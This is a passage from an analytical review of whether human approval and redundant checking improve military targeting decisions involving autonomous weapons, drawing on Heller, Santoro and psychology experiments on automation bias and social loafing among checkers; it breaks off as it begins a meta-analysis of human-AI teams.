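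Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, illustrates this in Military Times with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators got used to pressing P to proceed, in some cases hundreds of times a day. The software had serious flaws, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. A reviewer facing 999 false alerts and 90 true ones would probably learn the opposite habit and reject almost every alert, including those for real launchers.

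### The case for taking people out

Heller concludes from human weakness that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Training doesn't seem to cure that weakness. In a realistic shipboard simulation, experienced air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees. A machine can train on far more situations than a soldier, and because it has no fear of death, it can hold its fire until it is clearer whether a man is reaching for a weapon. Larry Lewis, a military analyst quoted by Brookings, similarly argues for letting an unmanned system risk destruction by moving closer for a better look.

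In Heller's account, people still decide what the weapon may attack. They make that decision when they program and activate the weapon, usually before the fighting starts, when they have time to think and are not under fire.

This argument is stronger for the truck than for the compound. The staff who study the compound already have weeks to do it and work in relative safety. They are more likely to go wrong by trusting an outdated record, and software would use the same record.

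Heller's evidence about machines is also thinner than his evidence about people. One of his examples is a commercial system that sorts photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. Suppose a launcher detector correctly classified 95 per cent of launchers and 95 per cent of other vehicles. Among the 100,000 vehicles, it would raise 95 true alerts and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A person with the same error rates would do no better, so matching human performance isn't enough when targets are rare.

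Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, says machines may soon do better than soldiers in the air and at sea, but does not claim they have caught up yet. Heller says machines could take decades to surpass soldiers in close fighting in dense cities, or might never do so.

### Control through design

Others want people to keep control but doubt that last-minute approval provides it. Dickerson calls it a design failure to have a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, develops the argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute.

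Santoro gives the example of a white van that appears after intelligence has linked a threat to one. The van alone means little, so a soldier looks at how it moves, when it appears and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them in a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which in his view is a poor safeguard. And if the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees little reason to expect one tired person to handle it better.

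Santoro also thinks an army should decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid killing civilians. Otherwise, two crews might treat the same van differently because one of them had a bad morning. He wants commanders and engineers to set this balance when they design the system, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is drifting instead of second-guessing each strike. Responsibility would extend to designers, buyers and commanders, with different consequences for honest mistakes and for negligence. Heller takes a similar view, called "meaningful human certification", in which people establish beforehand that a weapon can do a particular job at least as well as soldiers.

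Santoro's argument is persuasive for an approver who has "no more information than the system itself possesses", but it does not cover one who knows more. In the earlier example, a fourth reviewer with recent photographs cut the wrong approvals from 5.1 to about 1, while further reviewers using the old record could not get them below 5. A phone call to someone who lives near the compound might help as much as the photographs did. A final approval is therefore worth keeping if the approver has another source and enough time to use it.

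His argument about unfamiliar situations is weaker. A person may be no better than a model at identifying a strange vehicle, but may still realise that it is strange and wait. A model can do that only if its designers built in a way to recognise unfamiliar cases. Otherwise, it may give the vehicle a high score.

The system monitors that Santoro proposes would also face Bainbridge's problem, since they would spend most of their time watching a working system. They would easily spot a sudden doubling of strikes, but a steady stream of attacks on closed barracks might look normal to them because their screens would also list the buildings as barracks.

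Designers also cannot set the balance once and leave it. With the same software, 8 per cent of the detector's alerts were correct across the whole country, but 48 per cent were correct near the depots. If the launchers moved away from the depots, the threshold that commanders had approved for that area would produce a larger share of false alerts.

### Judgement at the point of force

Those who want a person to make each decision to kill have two arguments, one of which is about error. Heller discusses a case from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it, while a soldier could understand the mother's fear and see that the children are playing. Heller doubts that an exhausted, frightened soldier would do this reliably. But he concedes that if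 the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, a human would be better able to understand the scene.

The other argument doesn't depend on error rates. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, held that a machine can't do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". In passages that Heller quotes from *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic similarly argue that machines have no conception of the value of life. They ask whether programming a system in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment.

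No accuracy test could refute this second view. Heller replies that rejecting a weapon that would kill fewer civilians is ethically problematic. But people who think a death is worse when nobody decided on it individually can accept his figures and still disagree.

Much human warfare also fails this standard, however. The F-16 pilot above the clouds is a human at the point of force but has almost nothing to base a judgement on. A consistent defender of this position would have to object to that strike too, or accept that someone made the important judgement earlier, when studying the pictures. The second answer is close to Santoro's view.

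### Can human and machine error be compared?

Heller's case depends on comparing human and machine error rates. Bo, a researcher in international law, objects first that militaries keep much of their record secret. Without statistics on human targeting errors, nobody can say whether a machine's error rate is an improvement. States also haven't agreed on what rate would be acceptable.

She also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate. Armies mostly combine people with software, so the error behind a wrong strike may start as a labeller's assumption, pass through a program and reach an officer who has no time to check it. She cites a report by +972 Magazine in which an Israeli source described spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by the Lavender system. At that speed, an officer could clear the 1,089 vehicle alerts in about six hours. The law scholar Jonathan Kwik,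 whom Bo also cites, uses the term "forced errors" for human mistakes that earlier faults in the system made inevitable, and a record that blamed only the officer for such a mistake would misstate its cause.

Her last objection is that matching a picture to a category is a different activity from judging whether an attack is lawful, so comparing the two mistakes an output for a judgement.

Heller calls the lack of human statistics "a legitimate concern" but thinks that psychological experiments and shooting records partly fill the gap. On testing, he replies that soldiers also train in conditions unlike combat. He asks only whether a machine does at least as well as soldiers in a particular kind of situation, and says the state that wants to use the machine must show that it does. He accepts that teams of people and machines need study, and says that whether software helps or misleads them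 is an empirical question.

The objection about linked errors is a good reason not to divide a wrong strike into a human share and a machine share. But an army could still compare two complete chains, one with the software and one without, by running the test with planted errors on both. The comparison would include the officer's 20 seconds and the labeller's assumptions, because both are part of the chain. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* raises a related difficulty for the critics, arguing that they treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The test results would hold only for folders and conditions like those in the test. They also wouldn't settle whether an attack was proportionate when lawyers disagree, so Bo's conceptual objection still has some force there.

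The missing statistics are a bigger problem for Heller's argument than he admits. Scores from a firing range or a laboratory are weak evidence of how often a targeting staff mistakes a school for a barracks. Under his own rule, a state may use a machine only if it can show that the machine does at least as well as its staff, and it can't show that if it has never measured its staff's errors.

Heller also concludes that people belong in the loop if we can't trust the weapon and out of it if we can. That leaves out cases where the person and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose a program lets through 2 of 50 wrong targets and a reviewer working alone would let through 10. If their mistakes are independent, the two together would let through an average of only 0.4, though the reviewer would also reject some valid targets that the program had approved. The main reason to doubt that independence,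 given in Heller's 2023 article, is that people challenge a machine less as it proves more reliable. A reviewer who always agreed with the program would leave the number at 2 and only delay the strike.

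## Experiments that varied the number of people checking

Psychologists have tested how much a second checker adds by giving the same task to people working alone and in pairs.

The main reason to expect problems from adding checkers is social loafing, the shirking that Sagan warned about. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone, and they can also pay less attention. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on how people use automated aids, describes a 1989 experiment on spotting brief flashes on a screen, in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. But working with others can also make people try harder, for instance to make up for a weak partner.

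### Two people watching the same program

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin studied this with a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. A program diagnoses the state of each reaction chamber, and participants can check a diagnosis by clicking on the raw data, such as temperature and pressure. Checking takes effort because they have other jobs to do at the same time.

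In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues compared people who worked alone with people who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same program. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports that those with a crewmate made significantly fewer checks and were more likely to miss the program's failures. Manzey and two colleagues got a similar result in 2013. But neither team compared a pair's combined performance with one person's, and the people working alone did so well that a pair had little room to improve.

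Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison with 36 participants, all but one of them students. Each saw 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. The experimenters told participants working in pairs that only the team's result would count, and that a check by either partner would count for both.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.13, just below the 0.14 that psychologists conventionally call large. The gap widened over the session because people working alone gradually checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner fully checked, pairs averaged 125, which was not significantly more than the 112 for people working alone. If pairs had no real advantage, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about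 18 per cent of such experiments.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but their numbers also fit a partial loss. If both partners had worked as hard as people did alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, together they would have checked about 137 different diagnoses. The pairs checked 125, so they kept about half of the possible gain over the 112 that people checked alone. An experiment with 36 people is too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain. The program also never made a mistake during the session, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

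Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) did include failures for participants to find. Participants worked alone, with a partner under team evaluation only, or with a partner while expecting feedback on their own performance afterwards. Those with a partner and no individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so the pairs' combined results were better than one person's.

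A 25 per cent loss shouldn't usually cancel the benefit of a second person. With two independent reviewers on the list of 1,000 targets, the loss would raise wrong approvals from 2 to 8, still fewer than the 10 that one diligent reviewer lets through. If two people's misses are independent, a 25 per cent loss cancels the benefit only when a person working alone already catches about 89 per cent. So the people working alone in Cymek's experiments may have been very good, the partners may have missed the same failures, or the pairs may have gained too little for the experiments to detect.

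Individual feedback looks like an easy remedy, and one study supports it with a direct comparison. But participants only had to expect feedback once, at the end of a short session. A targeting reviewer who has approved folders for months without hearing about a mistake may stop expecting feedback. An army could keep providing it by planting known errors in some folders.

### One check after another

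The reviewers of a target folder usually work in sequence, and each can often see what the previous person concluded. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied sequential checking with another chemical-production task, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. In one experiment the second checker could not see the first checker's verdicts (a *blinded* check), and in the other the second checker saw verdicts from a highly reliable partner.

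*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments in which people checked for defects alone or in pairs. In the blinded experiment, neither checker loafed. In the unblinded one, the second checker put in much less effort and didn't use the time saved to do the other work better. The first checker, whose verdicts the partner would see, did not loaf. Pairs found more defects than people working alone in both experiments, so a second check was worth having even when the second person loafed.

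Cymek then tried a task with no competing work. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. A tenth of the images contained an E. The blinded experiment had 60 participants and the unblinded one had 57. In the unblinded experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were scripted. The script marked every E in the first 240 images and none in the last 80, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly become tired.

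| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: Es found, of 9 per 80 images | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Unblinded: Es found, of 9 in the last 80 images | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Unblinded: seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Unblinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In the blinded experiment, pairs found 71 per cent of the targets and people working alone found 40 per cent. Two people working independently, each with a 40 per cent catch rate, would together find about 64 per cent, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing. The effect size for the pairs' advantage was 0.57, far above the threshold for a large effect.

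The second inspectors in the unblinded experiment spent significantly less time per image than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. After 240 images in which somebody else had apparently found everything, they still found about as many of the last nine Es as people working alone did. Each group had only about twenty people, so Cymek could easily have missed a moderate drop.

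Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic would predict the pairs' extra false alarms. Cymek counted a mark by either partner as a mark by the pair, so a second inspector could add correct and incorrect marks but not remove any.

The script never marked an F or a patch of noise as an E, so the experiment couldn't show whether second inspectors would have accepted a false mark. This is probably the most important omission for targeting, where a reviewer who opens a folder already labelled "barracks" has to reject the label if it is wrong. Cymek's second inspectors only had to notice what a partner had missed.

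### When hiding the first verdict helps

The evidence for blinding is weaker than the evidence for individual feedback. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers loafed only when they saw the first verdicts. But in the letter search, pairs found 70 per cent of the last nine targets when blinded and 67 per cent when not. The blinded and unblinded versions were also separate experiments, so participants weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. In Dutch breast screening, which Cymek also cites, radiologists detected slightly more cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's result, but they also raised slightly more false alarms.

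The first checker's record may matter more than whether the second checker sees the first one's verdict. In a 1997 experiment on checking documents, Conte and Jacobs found that the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already read the document, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another experiment, people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks and other faults. The experimenters told some second inspectors that the first inspector was highly experienced, but the first inspector found only 66 per cent of the faults. Those second inspectors did as well as those told nothing about the first inspector's experience, presumably because they could see how much the first inspector had missed.

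Reviewers are therefore most likely to become careless when the first person's work is excellent. This may usually do little harm, since the first person leaves few mistakes to catch. But an imagery specialist who is almost always right may have the least attentive reviewers, who could then miss a rare mistake.

In targeting, the first verdict also can't be hidden from everyone who checks it. A second analyst can interpret the pictures without seeing the first analyst's answer, but a lawyer can't judge an attack on a barracks without knowing that somebody thinks the compound is a barracks.

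### A co-pilot who watches the same screen

Skitka tested whether a second person helped by having 144 American students fly simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in crews of two. An automated aid alerted them to events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events that required a response, and missing one was an *omission error*. It also gave six wrong instructions, and following one was a *commission error*. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either.

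Training reduced commission errors. Some participants were told that they *could* check the aid's instructions, others that they *must*, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no significant difference. None of the training significantly reduced omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the version published in 2000.

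Explaining a specific mistake therefore worked better than ordering people to verify everything, though the trained group still followed about 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Omission errors were probably harder to reduce because people had to notice an event without any instruction, even a wrong one, to cue them to look at their gauges. If the same holds for a launcher detector, training analysts to question its alerts might prevent wrong approvals without helping them find launchers it missed.

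In each crew, one person steered and pressed all the buttons, while the other watched the same screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems. The co-pilot could prevent an error only by noticing it and speaking up in time. Skitka and her colleagues didn't measure how closely each person watched, so their results can't show whether the partners loafed, distracted each other or trusted the aid. A companion study at a NASA centre found that crews of real pilots also made these errors, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

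### Biases that a group shares

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne, 2022) reports three large experiments on whether groups correct the inclinations that people share when making foreign-policy decisions. Unlike checking an image or a gauge, deciding whether to retaliate for an attack often has no right answer.

The experiments tested biases that can make people favour confrontation. In *reactive devaluation*, people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In *intentionality bias*, they are too ready to believe that somebody caused harm on purpose. People also tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Groups with a hierarchy did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous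 ones.

Simple voting would have the same problem. If each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the hawkish option because of a bias, a group of three voting by majority will choose it 65 per cent of the time, and a group of five 68 per cent. Majority voting makes a group slightly worse than its members when most of them lean the wrong way, although it helped on the list of 1,000 targets, where each reviewer was usually right. Discussion could help if a doubter persuaded the others, but in these experiments that apparently happened too rarely to reduce the bias.

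Wayne told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a cure-all for bad decisions. Kertzer suggested in the same article that Vladimir Putin might take riskier military action because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that deliberating with advisers probably wouldn't restrain him. His suggestion plausibly extends the loss-avoidance result, but the experiments didn't test advisers who feared their leader.

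The findings apply more directly to deciding whether to use force than to identifying a target. A targeting board could correct an analyst's misreading of a photograph and still share the commander's belief that the enemy meant to provoke a war. Adding members who also held that belief would probably not remove it.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Nurses' mistakes can kill, so many hospitals require two nurses to verify the patient and the dose before giving a high-risk drug. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow this rule and what makes them follow it more often, in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

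On errors, Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, who found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer medication errors or less harm than single-checking. Only three of its studies were of good quality. One found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes the same review as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. That conclusion is too strong, because a real benefit could easily go undetected with so few good studies.

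In an older comparison cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, there were 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the second nurse caused the whole difference, double-checking prevented 29 per cent of the errors, or about one for every 1,160 medications. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically, but it might matter a good deal in military decisions, where an error could be a strike on a school.

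A 29 per cent reduction is much less than the 80 per cent that an independent second reviewer achieved in the example of 1,000 targets. Some of the shortfall may be due to skipped checks. Observers have found that nurses do the required check for anywhere from about half of doses to almost all. When they do it, the second nurse may just confirm what the first one says. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven steps of a proper double-check, with no significant difference between the professions.

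The reasons are often practical. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, crowded medication rooms, time pressure, a low perceived risk and no available second nurse. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record each check have improved compliance in some hospitals, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. A barcode record can show that two people scanned a label, but not that both thought about the dose.

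The Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends selective double-checks so that the procedure doesn't become a ritual. This resembles the Joint Chiefs of Staff's advice to reserve vetting for the riskiest targets. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, gives the advice some support. Units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs detected errors better than units that checked everything. But the units reported their own errors, and because they chose their own policies, they may have differed in other ways.

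### From pairs to longer chains

The experiments on checking mostly compared one person with two, but at least eight people handled the information about the compound. Whether adding checkers helps depends heavily on how loafing grows with the size of the group. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each added person reduces individual reliability by about 15 per cent. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than a single operator, but larger crews do worse.

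This result depends on what the 15 per cent means. Suppose one person working alone catches 90 per cent of errors and people miss errors independently. If every added person lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, two people together catch 94 per cent, five catch 83 per cent and six catch only 62 per cent. If every added person instead lowers the rate by 15 per cent of its current value, six people still catch 95 per cent. For two people, the two patterns differ by less than one percentage point, so an experiment with pairs can't distinguish them.

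Most participants in the Berlin and American checking experiments were students or came from university participant pools, and nothing serious depended on their work. Real consequences might make people more careful. But Cymek suggests that loafing could be worse in ordinary workplaces, where people feel less observed than in a laboratory. Her participants also worked for only about an hour, so her experiment did not test how people check during night shifts months into a war.

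None of these experiments tested a targeting staff, and military rank could change the results in either direction. An officer who expects to answer personally for a wrong approval has a stronger version of the feedback that restored the pairs' advantage in 2018. But Zhao and colleagues report that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, and a captain reviewing a colonel's target might hesitate too. The partners in Cymek's letter search were strangers with equally little experience of the task, so neither had to contradict a superior.

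## Experiments on people advised by machines

Skitka's student pilots followed more than half of their automated aid's wrong instructions, whether they flew alone or in crews. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is reliable enough to follow. Both definitions depend on the machine's accuracy, so experimenters usually control the advice and count how often people take it.

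### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The researchers drew the public sample from an earlier survey in nine countries, selecting people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The experimenters described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either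 extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They decided at random whether each recommendation was right, regardless of the description, so about half of the advice was wrong.

The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder ones participants couldn't always see enough to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
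| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 9.0 per cent is a share of all the easier AI rounds, including those with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake, so it doesn't mean that the public resisted wrong advice 91 per cent of the time. The last row comes from a statistical model of 870 rounds with wrong advice, and its rates are about twice as high. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

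Even 18.2 per cent understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. Because there were only two possible answers, people who had first answered wrongly already agreed with the wrong advice. Only those who had first answered correctly could be misled, so they must have switched answers more than 18.2 per cent of the time.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem, because they seem to include people who were already right and kept their answer. If about half of the rounds had correct advice, then 45 per cent of all rounds is about 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice, which is far too high for real aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their reluctance to follow good advice. These counts can't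 support either conclusion, because they don't separate people who resisted a correction from people who didn't need one. The researchers say that their measure cannot fully distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

If exactly half of the public's 1,592 rounds had correct advice, a rough calculation shows that people changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 78 rounds (796 minus 718) and a right answer to a wrong one in 143. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 29 changes to a right answer and 20 to a wrong one. The cadets' numbers are small and depend on the assumed split, but AI advice probably made the public's answers worse and did the cadets little harm.

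### Why the cadets resisted better

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, and they scored 0.53 on an AI knowledge scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the public.

But the two groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person is still a beginner with AI. Yet they attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to tools that became common after 2022. All the cadets attended an American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the public came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the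 survey, in return for a little course credit.

The biggest difference between the cadets and the public may be skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, where chance would give 50. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep an answer when a teammate disagrees.

The gap between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores and AI background. Neither factor helped the model predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. Motivation, or the kind of person West Point admits, could explain the gap just as well.

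Cadets also changed their answers less in general. The paper gives two sets of rates, 6.5 per cent against 11.6 per cent and 14 per cent against 23 per cent, but in both the cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often. Someone who ignored every recommendation would score a perfect zero for automation bias. Ignoring the advice was a good policy in this experiment because the advice was right only half the time, but ignoring an aid that was right nine times out of ten would lead to more mistakes. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, whose crew, in their account, rejected a correct computer identification before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

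The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that the cadets weren't just stubborn. The description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy in the experiment, but paying attention to it would be sensible in a real headquarters.

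This experiment tested commission errors but, unlike Skitka's, not omission errors. Its results therefore apply to a detector's false alerts but not to the launchers it misses.

Automation bias could also be worse with a more reliable machine. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Results from an aid that was wrong half the time would therefore be a poor basis for predicting how cadets treat software that has been right for months.

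An army can over-rely on software even if none of its officers are biased, because its procedures may require them to accept the output. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds to check targets from Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong, and that the system's use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, training officers to be more sceptical would not address the main cause of the over-reliance.

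### A little experience of AI

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave the same aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States.

The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident about it. To test this, the researchers built a single index from people's familiarity with AI, their experience with using it or with programming, and their answers to two quiz questions.

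As expected, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with AI background. It was 20 per cent among people with the least background, 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent at the top.

The fall at the top of the curve is less certain than the rest, because few people scored that high. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that could reach 1, and only 25 of 9,016 people got both quiz questions fully right. The index also measures what people already knew, so the curve can't show that teaching someone about AI would move them along it. A short course might even bring complete beginners to the point where people rely on AI most.

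Changing an answer isn't necessarily an error. Horowitz and Kahn report how often changes helped among people who scored below 60 per cent in practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes made after advice from an algorithm were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is better evidence than the curve that AI experience helps people judge advice, although it covers only part of the sample.

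### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people decide in a simulation whether to fire a missile. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its responses would be random. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were right.

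| Measure | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than random guesses. It disagreed in only half of the rounds, and people almost never changed an answer it had confirmed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

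People gave way more often in the robot experiment than in the aircraft survey. Participants in the survey changed 23 per cent of their answers, but the advice contradicted them in only about half of the rounds, so they gave way roughly 46 per cent of the time when it did. People may have given way to the robot more often because the memory task was difficult. Students who kept their first answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way.

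Whether this was "overtrust" depends on what the participants could reasonably believe. Suppose someone is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. When they disagree, the robot is then 3.5 times as likely as the person to be right, so changing the answer makes sense. In the online experiment, people did rate the robot as more capable than themselves, but they were mistaken to do so without any evidence that the robot was accurate. An army could correct this by telling operators how the software performed in tests, if it has tested the software under similar conditions.

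Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". If officers behaved the same way, bad advice would cause more wrong rejections than wrong approvals. But Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble military procedure. Unlike these participants, a targeting officer can normally look at the evidence again.

### Human and machine advisers

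The robot's physical form had little effect on whether people deferred to it. Students deferred to a projection as readily as to a life-sized humanoid in the room. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an animated humanoid.

It isn't clear that people trust machines more than they trust other people. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. In the full nine-country survey, people followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but followed an AI still in training more often than a human still in training. Much of what these studies measure as automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

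Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found something similar among people who had worked with their assistants for much longer. For three months, 62 American military cadets did simulated command tasks with either a robot or a human assistant, which gathered intelligence and helped to validate targets. They then had to choose between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives in an imaginary wartime scenario. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again.

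This kind of question has no agreed right answer, so the cadets who changed their minds didn't make errors in the sense used for aircraft. Every cadet received the advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds if they had been asked twice without it. But if a commander can be talked into a trade-off and out of it again minutes later, the decision may depend heavily on which person or machine gave advice last.

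### Inspecting after a robot

In a targeting chain, software often works first and a person checks the result. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested this arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?* with 42 students who looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while the others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. The experimenters had scripted the marks, which were perfect for the first 240 pictures and missed five defects in the last 80.

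Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups spent the same time on each picture and uncovered about the same share of it with a movable viewing window. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. A headquarters wouldn't detect this by recording how long reviewers spent on each folder.

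The evidence for the difference is fairly weak, however. The result (Z = −1.83) reaches the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. With 42 people and five defects, the size of the loss is very uncertain.

The robot and a student together still found about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98 per cent, if the students left the robot's marks in place. The robot alone marked 91, or 94.8 per cent, and people working alone found about 80 per cent. Reduced attention made the students miss roughly one more defect.

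The script never marked a good board as defective. This made the students' job easier, because they only had to add what the robot had missed and never had to decide whether to overrule it.

### When a person and a machine do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

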